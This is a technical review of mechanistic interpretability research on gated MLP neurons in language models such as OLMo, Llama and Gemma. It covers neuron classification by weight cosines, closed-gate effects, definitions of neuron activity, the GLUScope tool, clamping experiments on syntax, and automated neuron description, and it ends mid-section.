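The gate–linear cosine does not affect a neuron's class, but a neuron that does not match the last column is an "atypical" member of its class. Suppose the gate and linear vectors are orthogonal and the output vector lies midway between them. The output vector then has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which makes the neuron an atypical enrichment neuron. Its output vector is also its positive effective encoder, so the neuron writes the same direction that activates it most strongly.

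At slightly lower cosines, a neuron can fall into the orthogonal-output class even though its output vector matches its positive effective encoder. For example, if the output vector has a cosine of 0.45 with each of two orthogonal reading vectors, the neuron falls into this class, but its output vector has a cosine of 0.64 with its positive effective encoder.

The example uses two perpendicular directions in the residual stream, one for the prediction *review* and one for the expectation of a verb. Gerstner and Schütze use these two concepts as their running example. The table shows what a SwiGLU neuron of each class, in its ideal form and with vectors of length 1, writes for three inputs. "Review 2, verb 3" means that the input's dot products with the two directions are 2 and 3.

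| Class | Gate reads | Linear reads | Output vector | Review 2, verb 3 | Review −2, verb 3 | Review 2, verb −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enrichment | review | review | review | +3.52 review | +0.48 review | +3.52 review |
| depletion | review | review | minus review | −3.52 review | −0.48 review | −3.52 review |
| conditional enrichment | verb | review | review | +5.72 review | −5.72 review | −0.54 review |
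| conditional depletion | verb | review | minus review | −5.72 review | +5.72 review | +0.54 review |
| proportional change | review | verb | review | +5.28 review | −0.72 review | −1.76 review |
| orthogonal output | review | verb | something else | +5.28 of it | −0.72 of it | −1.76 of it |

The ideal enrichment neuron can only add *review*, because its reading vectors are parallel. The conditional enrichment neuron amplifies the existing amount of *review*, positive or negative, when the model predicts a verb. In the last column the model does not predict a verb, so the gate value is negative, and the two conditional classes swap effects at about a tenth of the strength. The proportional change neuron writes an amount of *review* that depends on how strongly the model predicts a verb. The orthogonal output neuron does not change the amount of *review*.

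Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in the first five classes input manipulators, since they write to a direction that they also read.

### Twelve models

They applied the classification to twelve models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, their main example, 25% of neurons are input manipulators, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of the model's input manipulators, or about a fifth of all its neurons, are conditional enrichment neurons.

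For OLMo-7B, they give full counts:

| Class | Typical | Atypical | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| orthogonal output | 192,377 | – | 54.6% |
| conditional enrichment | 121,673 | 674 | 34.7% |
| proportional change | 23,814 | 128 | 6.8% |
| conditional depletion | 12,439 | 44 | 3.5% |
| depletion | 243 | 604 | 0.24% |
| enrichment | 24 | 236 | 0.07% |

Unconditional enrichment and depletion are rare because they usually require the gate and linear vectors to align, and in most neurons those vectors are close to orthogonal. Most of the few neurons in these two classes are atypical.

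The layer pattern is similar in all twelve models. The median cosine between linear and output vectors is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers. The relatively few input manipulators in Llama's late layers are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

The first layer differs a lot between models. In Yi-6B, 68% of its neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. That share then drops to almost zero before rising to about 25% in layers 11 to 17. The OLMo models also have a group of conditional depletion neurons after the peak of conditional enrichment. In OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, this group makes up 17% of layer 9.

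Gerstner and Schütze call their 0.5 threshold permissive. It is permissive as a test of whether a neuron writes what it reads, because at a cosine of 0.5 (a 60-degree angle) only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the reading vector. Relative to chance, the threshold is very strict, at about thirty times the typical cosine between two random vectors in OLMo-7B's residual stream. Training must therefore have produced the 35% of neurons in the conditional enrichment class.

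Most neurons fall below the threshold and are classed as orthogonal-output, but Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster around zero when they plotted each neuron by its cosines. Many of these neurons belong to clusters centred at clearly positive or clearly negative linear–output cosines, so they too write partly along a direction they read. Almost no neuron reaches the ideal cosine of 1, so the typical input manipulator seems to add something related to what it detected rather than a copy of it.

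Later work uses a coarser split that avoids the threshold. *Weakening neurons*, a 2026 paper by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, sorts gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones and compares them with mismatched pairs of reading and output vectors. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) call a neuron strengthening if its linear and output vectors have a positive dot product and weakening otherwise. Before taking the dot product, they multiply in the normalisation step's gains, learned factors that rescale each coordinate of the residual stream before the layer reads it. Uneven gains can tilt the direction a neuron reads away from its raw weight vector. By this measure, between 53% and 91% of the neurons in the middle layers of ten gated models are strengthening. These shares are higher than the class counts would suggest because they include neurons whose two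 vectors are only weakly aligned.

### Examples from OLMo-7B

For each class, Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from the last few layers of OLMo-7B. They compared its three vectors with the model's token directions, then looked for its largest positive and negative activations in 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data.

Neuron 28.4737 (number 4,737 in layer 28, counting from zero) is an enrichment neuron. Its output vector promotes *review* and related tokens, and both of its reading vectors point in roughly the same direction as the output vector. Its largest activation, 13.75, came on the line break after the description of an e-book, where a review often begins. Its most negative activation was only −2.25.

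Neuron 29.10900 is a conditional depletion neuron whose output vector promotes *these*. Both reading vectors point away from *these*, and the gate vector also points towards *today* and *nowadays*. The neuron therefore activates when the model predicts a word like *nowadays* but not *these*, and it then adds *these*, which depletes the direction "not *these*". This makes sense because *these* can begin the phrase *these days*, which means the same as *nowadays*. The largest activation, 12.79, came at the end of a clause about how quickly social media tools come and go.

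Neuron 30.10972, a proportional change neuron, promotes *when* by activating negatively. Its gate value is positive when the model does not yet predict *when*, and its linear value is negative when the model predicts words such as *timing* and *dates*. If both conditions hold, the neuron subtracts its output vector, which makes *when* more likely. If the model predicts neither *when* nor the time-related words, the neuron activates positively and suppresses *when* further. Its strongest negative activation was −6.14, and its strongest positive activation was 2.67.

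The depletion example, a neuron concerned with *again*, is harder to interpret, partly because its effect changes when the gate value is weakly negative.

Some neurons fall very close to the boundary between two classes. The *review* neuron has a gate–output cosine of 0.505, so it only just qualifies for enrichment. The *these* neuron has one of −0.499, and a change of 0.001 would move it from conditional depletion to depletion. The neuron for *well*, another of the six, counts as conditional enrichment, although its gate–output cosine of 0.41 is far from the ideal of zero. All three are double-checking neurons or nearly so, and Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that conditional neurons often behave much like their unconditional counterparts.

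These examples illustrate the classes but are poor evidence about typical neurons. Gerstner and Schütze picked them from the 1,729 neurons (about 0.5% of the model's total) whose output vectors most clearly promote or suppress a small set of tokens. Most of these neurons are in the last layers, far from the early-middle layers where conditional enrichment dominates.

A study of ungated neurons suggests how much this selection matters. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained three copies of an ungated GELU model with 405 million parameters and examined every neuron. Only one neuron in twelve moved the next-token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten of all neurons moved the scores less than that, wrote in a direction opposed to their own reading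 vectors, and passed their contribution to neurons in later layers. Token lists are a natural way to describe neurons that act directly on the prediction, but they may reveal little about the others.

Gerstner and Schütze also give informal notes on neurons in layer 4, chosen because they looked interesting. Neuron 4.6517 activates on *Ireland*. Its gate vector matches words related to Ireland and other Celtic nations, its linear vector matches *Irish* and *Dublin* among many other things, and its output vector points away from *UK* and *London*. The neuron seems to add facts related to a name it detects, but one can find a similar explanation for many lists of words.

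The classification does not depend on these interpretations. But Gerstner and Schütze found that cosine similarity, a geometric measure, does not always reflect similarity in meaning. Nearly orthogonal vectors may represent the same concept, and similar vectors may represent related but different concepts.

### The enrichment and depletion hypotheses

Gerstner and Schütze link conditional enrichment in the early-middle layers and depletion in the last layers to two earlier accounts of how language models process text. In 2023, Geva and colleagues proposed that an early step in recalling a fact is to enrich the subject's representation with related concepts, so that the vector for *Ireland*, for example, comes to include information about Dublin. In 2024, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark divided a model's layers into stages, including a "feature engineering" stage and a late "residual sharpening" stage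 that removes information not needed to predict the next token.

The enrichment hypothesis is that conditional enrichment neurons carry out the feature engineering stage, and the depletion hypothesis is that depletion neurons carry out the sharpening. The evidence for the enrichment hypothesis is that the neurons are in about the right layers and that their cosines are positive but well below 1, as one would expect of neurons that write concepts related to the ones they read. The evidence for the depletion hypothesis is mostly which layers the depletion neurons are in.

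Both hypotheses are about what neurons cause, so the obvious test is to disable the neurons (an ablation) and measure what the model can no longer do. The 2025 paper contains no ablations, but Gerstner and Schütze say they plan to run them.

The class names obscure what a neuron does when its gate value is negative. In the worked example, the conditional enrichment neuron subtracted a little *review* in that case. Gate values are usually negative. In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, between 62% and 83% of gates were closed (g ≤ 0) at a given token. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's linear–output cosine and how often its gate value is positive, so the neurons whose weights look most like enrichment tend to have open gates least often.

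How much the closed state matters depends on the gate values. Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron has g = 1 on a fifth of tokens and g = −1 on the rest. SiLU returns 0.73 in the first case and −0.27 in the second. The average over all tokens is −0.07, so on average the neuron slightly weakens the direction it reads.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan show that such small subtractions add up. When they nudged the input of a feed-forward layer in a random direction, the layer subtracted 15% to 46% of the nudge on average in the ten gated models. The strengthening neurons whose gates were closed accounted for at least 59% of this effect in every model.

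Dam and Gopalakrishnan also removed the previous layer's contribution from the input of a feed-forward layer and measured how the layer's output along that contribution changed. They call this change damping, and it again came mostly from strengthening neurons with closed gates. The layer damped the previous layer's contribution less at the same token than at another token. Patrawala and colleagues had earlier suggested that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's result counts against that interpretation, because the layers appear to shrink whatever they read.

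This result is still consistent with a narrower form of the enrichment hypothesis. The shrinkage is an average over directions, and the layers still amplified between a fifth and a third of them. A neuron may add facts about Ireland strongly on the few tokens where its gate opens and subtract them weakly everywhere else. In that case, its weights would indicate the correct sign for the rare, strong effects but the wrong sign for the common, weak ones. Ablating the neuron entirely would mix the two effects, so a good test would treat open and closed gates separately.

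### The contrast with ungated models

Older models, which have no gates, seem to have the opposite layer pattern. According to Gerstner and Schütze, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2, whose feed-forward layers use GELU, neurons with opposed reading and output vectors occur mostly in the earlier layers. These would count as depletion neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) found neurons in the early layers of OPT, a ReLU model, that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. They identified these neurons from activations rather than weights, so these may not be the same kind of neuron as those found in GPT-2.

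Gurnee and colleagues also define "suppression neurons", but only by their output vectors, which strongly lower the scores of a small set of tokens. The output vectors of "prediction neurons" strongly raise such scores. Both kinds occur mainly in the final layers, in both GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. The contrast between gated and ungated models is therefore about whether neurons oppose what they read, not whether they lower the scores of particular tokens.

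GPT-2 and OPT differ from Llama and OLMo in much more than gating, including their training data, training length and the way they encode word order. Oh and colleagues help separate these explanations by training ungated GELU models from scratch on recent web text, with the rotary position encoding that Llama uses. In models with 4 to 12 layers, nearly all neurons in the early layers had output vectors opposed to their reading vectors. The share with aligned vectors rose to between a quarter and a half in the second half of the layers. The early opposition therefore does not depend on old data or on GPT-2's position encoding.

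The models also learn this opposition. About half the neurons were opposed at initialisation, as expected by chance, but after training 83% were opposed in the 405-million-parameter models. Partway through training their smallest models, Oh and colleagues shuffled which output vector went with which reading vector. Each output vector then turned towards the output vector that had originally been paired with its new reading vector. In the 405-million-parameter models, the neurons with the strongest pairing became opposed within the first few percent of training. This did not happen when the researchers trained small models on the same tokens in random order, so it depends on something in the structure of text.

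### Whether gating explains it

A small calculation shows why gated and ungated models might need different weights to do the same thing. Nudge the input of a SwiGLU neuron slightly, and its activation changes by approximately

SiLU(g) × (linear vector · nudge) + SiLU′(g) × u × (gate vector · nudge)

where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. If the nudge lies along the linear vector and the gate vector is orthogonal to it, only the term with SiLU(g) remains. This term is negative whenever g is negative. A strengthening neuron with a closed gate therefore reduces the direction it reads.

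In an ungated neuron, the corresponding factor is the slope of the activation function. ReLU's slope is never negative, and GELU's is negative only for inputs below −0.75, where its size never exceeds 0.13. An ungated neuron with aligned vectors can therefore hardly weaken what it reads. If training favours layers that shrink their input, an ungated model has to use opposed vectors, while a gated model can use aligned vectors and leave most of its gates closed.

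Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that their ten gated models damped the previous layer's contribution mainly through strengthening neurons with closed gates, whereas the ungated models that damped it did so through active neurons with opposed vectors. Pythia-160m, an ungated model, damped it by 36%, as strongly as many gated ones. Neither OPT-1.3B, which has no gates, nor gpt-oss-20b, a gated mixture of experts that they measured in 4-bit form, showed damping.

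Oh and colleagues reached a compatible result by measuring each neuron's average effect over real inputs rather than relying on its weights alone. In their GELU models with 124 million and 405 million parameters, the two methods agreed on the sign for 96% to 99% of neurons. In the first layers of OLMo-1B, which is gated, the weights suggested strengthening but the measured effect was weakening. So at least part of the contrast between gated and ungated models comes from interpreting their weights in the same way. Early layers in both kinds of model can weaken what they read, even when the cosines have opposite signs.

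Experiments that change the activation function give more direct evidence. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained models with 51 million parameters without the negative part of the gate's curve. These models had only 32% of the usual damping, and with two seeds their loss was indistinguishable from that of unmodified models. They also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part. Before this, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine of −0.184, so each layer partly cancelled the one before. Afterwards the cosine was +0.021, compared with −0.170 in models given the same extra training with the original activation. The change raised the loss by 0.165, so a model that had learned with the cancellation performed worse without it.

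These experiments show that the negative part of the curve causes most of the shrinkage in gated models, but not that it causes the positive cosines in early layers. If it does, a model trained from scratch with a ReLU gate, which has no negative part, should develop opposed vectors early on, as GPT-2 did. Oh and colleagues trained a SwiGLU model that matched one of their GELU models in size and training data, which is the right kind of comparison. In both models, the pairing of reading and output vectors was far from random, but the score they used does not distinguish aligned pairs from opposed ones.

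Training length may also matter. Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed OLMo-1B from 2 billion to 3 trillion training tokens. At first, most of its average damping came from open-gated neurons with opposed vectors, much as in an ungated model. Later, strengthening neurons with closed gates became the main source. Oh and colleagues trained their models on at most 8 billion tokens, and a gated model at that stage might still look more like an ungated one.

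None of this explains the late layers, where the cosines of gated models turn negative and those of the small GELU models become more positive. Oh and colleagues found that the 16 neurons with the strongest pairing in the last layer of OLMo-1B amplified what they read, although the layer's median linear–output cosine is negative. Closed gates could also produce this mismatch, because a weakening neuron adds a little of what it reads when its gate value is negative. If that is common in other models, many late neurons with depletion-like weights would strengthen their input on most tokens, and the depletion hypothesis would apply only to tokens that open their gates.

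## When a gated neuron counts as active

Anyone who lists the neurons active on a word, or the words that activate a neuron, needs a rule for what counts as active. An ungated ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, so the obvious rule is to count the neuron as active when its activation is positive. A SwiGLU or GEGLU neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, and at least three rules are possible: the gate value is above zero, the activation is large in absolute value, or the activation is among the k largest in the layer.

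The table shows the results of these rules for four SwiGLU neurons with invented values. Here, an activation counts as large if its magnitude exceeds 1, and k is 2.

| Neuron | g | u | Activation | Gate above zero | Size above 1 | Top 2 by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | yes | no | no |
| B | −1 | −6 | 1.61 | no | yes | no |
| C | 0.5 | −7 | −2.18 | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2.86 | yes | yes | yes |

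Neuron A writes little despite its open gate because the value the gate multiplies is close to zero. Neuron B writes nine times as much with a closed gate, if the two neurons' output vectors are equally long. Ranking by signed value instead of absolute value would put B in the top two and drop C, although C writes more than B.

A clear advantage of the gate rule is that the arbitrary choices of sign and scale in a neuron's weights do not affect it. A threshold on activation size depends on scale, unless one weights each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector. For example, doubling B's linear vector and halving its output vector would give B the largest activation in the layer, 3.23. Ranking different texts for a single neuron avoids the problem, because rescaling multiplies all of that neuron's activations by the same factor.

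The rules also give very different counts. If 62% to 83% of gates are closed, as in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's models, the gate rule would count about 2,400 to 5,400 of a layer's 14,336 neurons as active on each token. A top-k rule counts k neurons on every token, regardless of the size of the layer's output.

### Definitions in published studies

Some studies still define activity with the formula for an ungated layer. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) treats each column of the layer's first matrix as a neuron, and computes its activation by applying the activation function to the dot product of the input and that column. Applied to the gate branch of a SwiGLU model, this formula would give SiLU(g) and ignore u, so neuron A would score 1.76 and neuron B −0.27. For some models, the paper instead uses the values that enter the down matrix, which in a gated layer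 are the full products. The choice affects which neurons a study selects, but ablating a selected neuron by setting either SiLU(g) or the full product to zero has the same effect, because the neuron then adds nothing to the layer's output.

A fixed threshold is another option. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) counts a neuron in Phi-2, an ungated GELU model, as firing when its activation exceeds 0.5, which requires a GELU input above about 0.67. In Phi-2 the threshold discards only small values, since GELU never falls below −0.17. Activations in a gated model can also be large and negative, so the same threshold would discard half of the large ones, including neuron C's.

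Gerstner and Schütze sorted OLMo-7B's neurons into those that promote particular tokens and those that suppress them, which required knowing the usual sign of each neuron's activation. They guessed the sign from the weights. If the gate and linear vectors have a positive cosine similarity, g and u should usually share a sign, so the activation should usually be positive. They call this guess "not very trustworthy", and one of their case studies contradicts it.

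### GLUScope

That case study used GLUScope, a tool that separates the four sign cases. Older tools, such as Neel Nanda's 2022 website Neuroscope, show the texts that activate each neuron most strongly but don't separate the gate from the linear branch. Gerstner and Schütze found no existing tool that separated the two.

They ran OLMo-7B-0424 on a random sample of Dolma, the model's public training data. The sample has just over 20 million tokens in 45,734 texts, each cut off at 1,024 tokens. For each of the model's 352,256 neurons, they counted how often each sign case occurred. For each case, they also recorded the average and the 16 most extreme values of g, SiLU(g), u and the activation, and the texts where these extremes occurred. Each text appears at most once in a list of extremes, so one repetitive document cannot fill it.

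The run took about five days on one A100 graphics card. The website shows only a few selected neurons, but anyone can generate a page for another neuron from the stored data in under a minute. The counts can also be used to study the whole model, for example by correlating neurons' weights with how often their gates open. The tool does not work directly on mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent large models.

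A known weakness of lists of extremes is that they show only what produces a neuron's strongest activations. The neuron may respond to something else on the thousands of tokens where its activation is moderate. Dividing the lists by sign case reduces this problem, but no way of dividing them removes it.

### The *again* neuron

Neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, shows why the division can matter. In GLUScope, its output vector promotes *again*, while its gate and linear vectors both point away from *again* and have a cosine similarity of 0.72. If the layer's inputs were spread evenly over all directions, g and u would have the same sign 75% of the time, and g would be positive and u negative only 12% of the time. In the Dolma sample, that last combination occurred 67.7% of the time. The real inputs must therefore be spread very unevenly relative to these two vectors, which is why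 the weights alone gave the wrong sign.

| g | u | Share of tokens | Effect on *again* | Pattern in the largest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | next word is often *meanwhile*, *instead* or *later* |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | raises it | *again* is the next word, or a plausible one |
| positive | positive | 15% with the row below | raises it | none obvious |
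| negative | positive | see above | lowers it | none obvious |

The neuron's link to *again* is clearest when both values are negative. Many of the largest activations in this case are on *once*, as in *once again*. The neuron then adds a little of *again* to a residual stream in which the word already ranks high. In the most common case, it subtracts *again* where a different adverb follows. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it may be ruling out *again* in favour of these similar words.

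The activations that support *again* never exceed 1.58, whereas the neuron's extremes are 3.48 and −5.12. A tool that listed only the strongest positive examples would show *door* followed by *often*, then the end of *volcanoes* followed by *body*, and a reader would probably conclude that the neuron has no clear meaning. A rule that required an open gate would exclude the *again* examples, even though the linear value u in the strongest of them must have been large and negative. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with a closed gate requires u to be about −5.7 or lower.

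This is only one neuron out of 352,256, and Gerstner and Schütze chose it because its output vector is easy to read. They identified the patterns by eye from the most extreme examples, so 17.34% is how often the sign case occurs, not how often *again* would fit the context. They also did not remove the small positive activations to test whether the model then predicts *again* less often.

### One neuron with two sets of signs

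The 2025 paper on input-output classes describes this neuron with the signs of its linear and output vectors reversed, which makes the two accounts look contradictory but leaves the neuron's function unchanged. In that paper, the output vector points away from *again*, the linear vector points towards it, and, surprisingly, the neuron often activates positively.

| | 2025 paper | GLUScope |
|---|---|---|
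| gate vector | away from *again* | away from *again* |
| linear vector | towards *again* | away from *again* |
| output vector | away from *again* | towards *again* |
| gate–linear cosine | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| activation before *Meanwhile* | 5.12 | −5.12 |
| activation on *door*, before *often* | −3.48 | 3.48 |
| signs of g and u on *once* | negative, positive | negative, negative |
| activation on *once* | negative | positive |
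| effect on *again* at *once* | raises it | raises it |

The gate vector, whose sign can't be chosen by convention, is the same in both columns. The cosine between the linear and output vectors is also the same, at −0.85, so the neuron belongs to the depletion class in both accounts. On *once*, the 2025 version multiplies a negative activation by a vector that points away from *again*, while GLUScope multiplies a positive activation by a vector that points towards it, so the neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream in both.

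The reversal probably comes from how the weights were prepared. According to Oh and colleagues, later work by Gerstner and others removes the arbitrary sign before comparing neurons. Choosing signs so that the gate and linear vectors have a positive cosine would turn the 2025 version into GLUScope's. Without such a convention, two papers can use different names for the same sign case, and only the sign of g can be compared between them.

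### Wasserstein neurons

Interventions give better evidence than text examples that negative gate values matter. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set negative gate values to zero in a small group of neurons and measured which abilities the models lost.

They chose the neurons by the distribution of their gate values. For each neuron, they collected g over the test set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and rescaled the values to mean 0 and variance 1. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between this distribution and a standard normal, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. Neurons with a large distance are called Wasserstein neurons, a group Sawmya and colleagues had identified earlier. The gate values of these neurons often form several clusters instead of a single bell curve,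 and in models with smooth activation functions much of this structure lies below zero.

Kong and colleagues want to know how strongly a neuron separates similar inputs, and they use the Wasserstein distance as a convenient substitute. They measure the separation itself by drawing random pairs of inputs, dividing the difference between the neuron's two values by the distance between the two inputs (both normalised), and averaging the ratios. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two measures select largely the same neurons. In each layer, the neurons in the top 1% on both measures make up 67% to 83% of those in the top 1% on either. The overlap between the Wasserstein distance and skewness is only 24% to 53%, so the distance does not simply pick out lopsided distributions.

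The main experiments used three SwiGLU models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base. In the 1% of neurons with the largest distances in each layer, Kong and colleagues replaced g with max(0, g) before SiLU. Since SiLU(0) is 0, these neurons output nothing when their gates are closed, whatever the linear value, and work as before when their gates are open. In Llama, the change affects about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer.

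They compared this with two controls. In the first, they made the same change to an equal number of random neurons, repeating this ten times. In the second, they changed the neurons with the smallest distances, adding more until perplexity on WikiText-2 had risen as much as it did for the Wasserstein neurons. That took 40% of all neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. Matching perplexity matters because any damage to a model is likely to lower its scores on grammar tests.

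### What the clamping damaged

Both grammar tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is correct when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a wide range of grammatical phenomena. TSE has about 350,000 pairs covering three of them: subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as *themselves*, and words such as *ever* that need a negative context. Kong and colleagues also ran eight multiple-choice tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a simple average for the eight multiple-choice tests.

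| Model | Test | Unmodified | Wasserstein 1% | Matched perplexity | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | other eight | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | other eight | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
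| | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| | other eight | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons reduced TSE accuracy almost to chance. The perplexity-matched control slightly raised TSE accuracy but hurt performance on the other tests much more. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, meaning that each intervention mainly harms the ability that the other spares. This is good evidence that the two groups of neurons contribute differently in these two models.

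The effect is much less uniform than the term "double dissociation" suggests. On BLiMP, the broader grammar test, Llama lost only 3.7 points and Mistral 5.4. Qwen shows no double dissociation, because clamping its Wasserstein neurons also lowered the average of the other eight tests slightly more than the control did. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that Qwen's grammar scores still fell more than its other scores. Their average over the three models does show the dissociation, but that result comes from Llama and Mistral.

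More detailed results from Llama fit the grammatical interpretation. Compared with the matched control, the additional prediction errors were mostly on determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation, not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Early layers mattered most. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons in just the first four layers increased errors on words like *ever* by 20%, and the damage grew as Kong and colleagues clamped more layers.

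### Whether the sign carries information

Kong and colleagues tried three other changes to the activation function of the same kind of neuron. Replacing SiLU with a straight line for positive g made little difference. Removing the positive side did more damage than removing the negative side, as expected, because SiLU's values are larger on the positive side. Reversing the sign of SiLU's output for negative g did the most damage, raising perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277 when applied to 2% of neurons in each layer.

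They conclude that the sign of the negative values carries essential information. Part of the difference arises because reversing a value moves it twice as far as setting it to zero, but that is probably not enough to explain the whole gap. Zeroing the negative side of 2% of neurons roughly doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, adding about 0.7 to log-perplexity, while the reversal added 5.9 to log-perplexity.

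None of these changes replaces the negative values with their average. Zeroing the values removes both their average and their variation between tokens, whereas averaging would remove only the variation. That would help to distinguish a neuron whose closed-gate activations vary informatively from one that mostly supplies a constant the later layers depend on.

Kong and colleagues give an example of informative variation from Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model. They took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and examined the ten that one early neuron separated most strongly relative to the tokens' similarity. The tokens in these pairs were mostly function words, such as *for* and *the*. In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron's inputs to GELU were both negative but differed in size. GELU preserves such differences. It returns −0.17 at −0.75 and almost zero at −3, whereas ReLU would return zero for both.

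This mechanism seems less common in Llama. The most strongly separated pairs there usually had one positive and one negative gate value, although pairs with two negative values were more frequent in early layers than in later ones. Clamping also did more damage in layers with more of these double-negative pairs. Kong and colleagues treat that correlation as only suggestive, because clamping erases the difference between two negative values by construction.

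### How far the result reaches

Many earlier studies of neurons treated smooth activation functions as if they were ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze quote Gurnee and colleagues, who in 2023 called GELU "essentially the same activation as a ReLU" and asked for case studies of mechanisms that use its negative values. The analysis of the *again* neuron is such a case study, and the clamping experiments show that the negative values can affect behaviour.

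For a typical neuron, though, the assumption is nearly harmless. Clamping the negative side of a random 1% of neurons lowered scores by at most 0.3 points on either grammar test in any of the three models. Raising perplexity as much as clamping the Wasserstein 1% did required clamping the 20% to 50% of neurons with the smallest distances. If the effects add up, each of those neurons mattered, on average, between a twentieth and a fiftieth as much as one in the Wasserstein 1%. But a layer has so many of them that treating all its gates as ReLU would still be a serious error.

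Kong and colleagues also selected neurons and clamped them by g alone, ignoring u, so their results combine two closed-gate cases, one where u is positive and one where it is negative. In the *again* neuron, one of these cases raises the word's score and the other lowers it. Clamping g only where u has a given sign would show which case the grammatical effect depends on, and GLUScope's counts could help decide where to try this.

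Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small models from the start without the negative part of the gate's curve, and these reached the same loss as ordinary models. A network that never has negative gate outputs can therefore apparently learn to perform the same functions in other ways. Kong and colleagues describe the negative region as necessary for syntax, but this is true, at most, of models that have already learned to use it.

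## Describing gated neurons in words

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, too many for people to describe one by one, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and keep the excerpts on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Show these excerpts, with the activating words marked, to a language model called the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
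3. Give the description and some new text to another language model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this procedure in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older model without gates. Most scores were low, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, and only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons scored above 0.7.

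The first step is useful by itself because people can read the excerpts directly. One public dataset has 32 excerpts for each neuron in Llama-3-8B. They come from running the model on 4 million segments of web text, which took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. The dataset includes only the highest activations, which leaves out a lot in a gated model.

### Why positive peaks can mislead

GPT-2's neurons never have large negative activations, so a list of a neuron's highest activations includes all the large ones. In a gated model, such a list misses the large negative activations, which Shabalin and Piotrowski found to be about as common as the large positive ones in Gemma 3 4B. Bills and colleagues' simulator predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 10, which cannot represent negative values.

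In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) analyse neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small GEGLU model, and this matters for that neuron.

| | Positive activations | Negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with extreme activations | comparison operators in C code; a formal passage about plus and minus | "it wasn't until 1817"; "for many years" |
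| Strongest example given | 2.76 | −4.53 |
| Tokens the neuron then promotes | *negative*, *positive*, dashes, closing brackets | *until*, *wasn't*, *didn't*, *waiting* |

This neuron's highest positive activations occur on texts with minus signs and opposites. Texts about delay produce negative activations that are larger in magnitude, so a description based only on the highest activations would miss them. The gate opens for both kinds of text, and the linear value determines the sign of the activation.

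Which half they would miss is also arbitrary, because the sign of a neuron's activation is a convention. If the linear and output vectors were both reversed, the neuron would compute the same function, but its highest activations would be on texts about delay, and the standard procedure would give it a completely different description.

### Transluce's descriptions of Llama

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, avoided this problem by describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, once from the excerpts with the most positive activations and once from those with the most negative. The two descriptions are often related. For example, one neuron's most negative activations came in texts about Portland, Puget Sound and a town in Washington State, and its most positive came in texts that mentioned the East Coast, the eastern Sierra and a time in the US Eastern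 zone.

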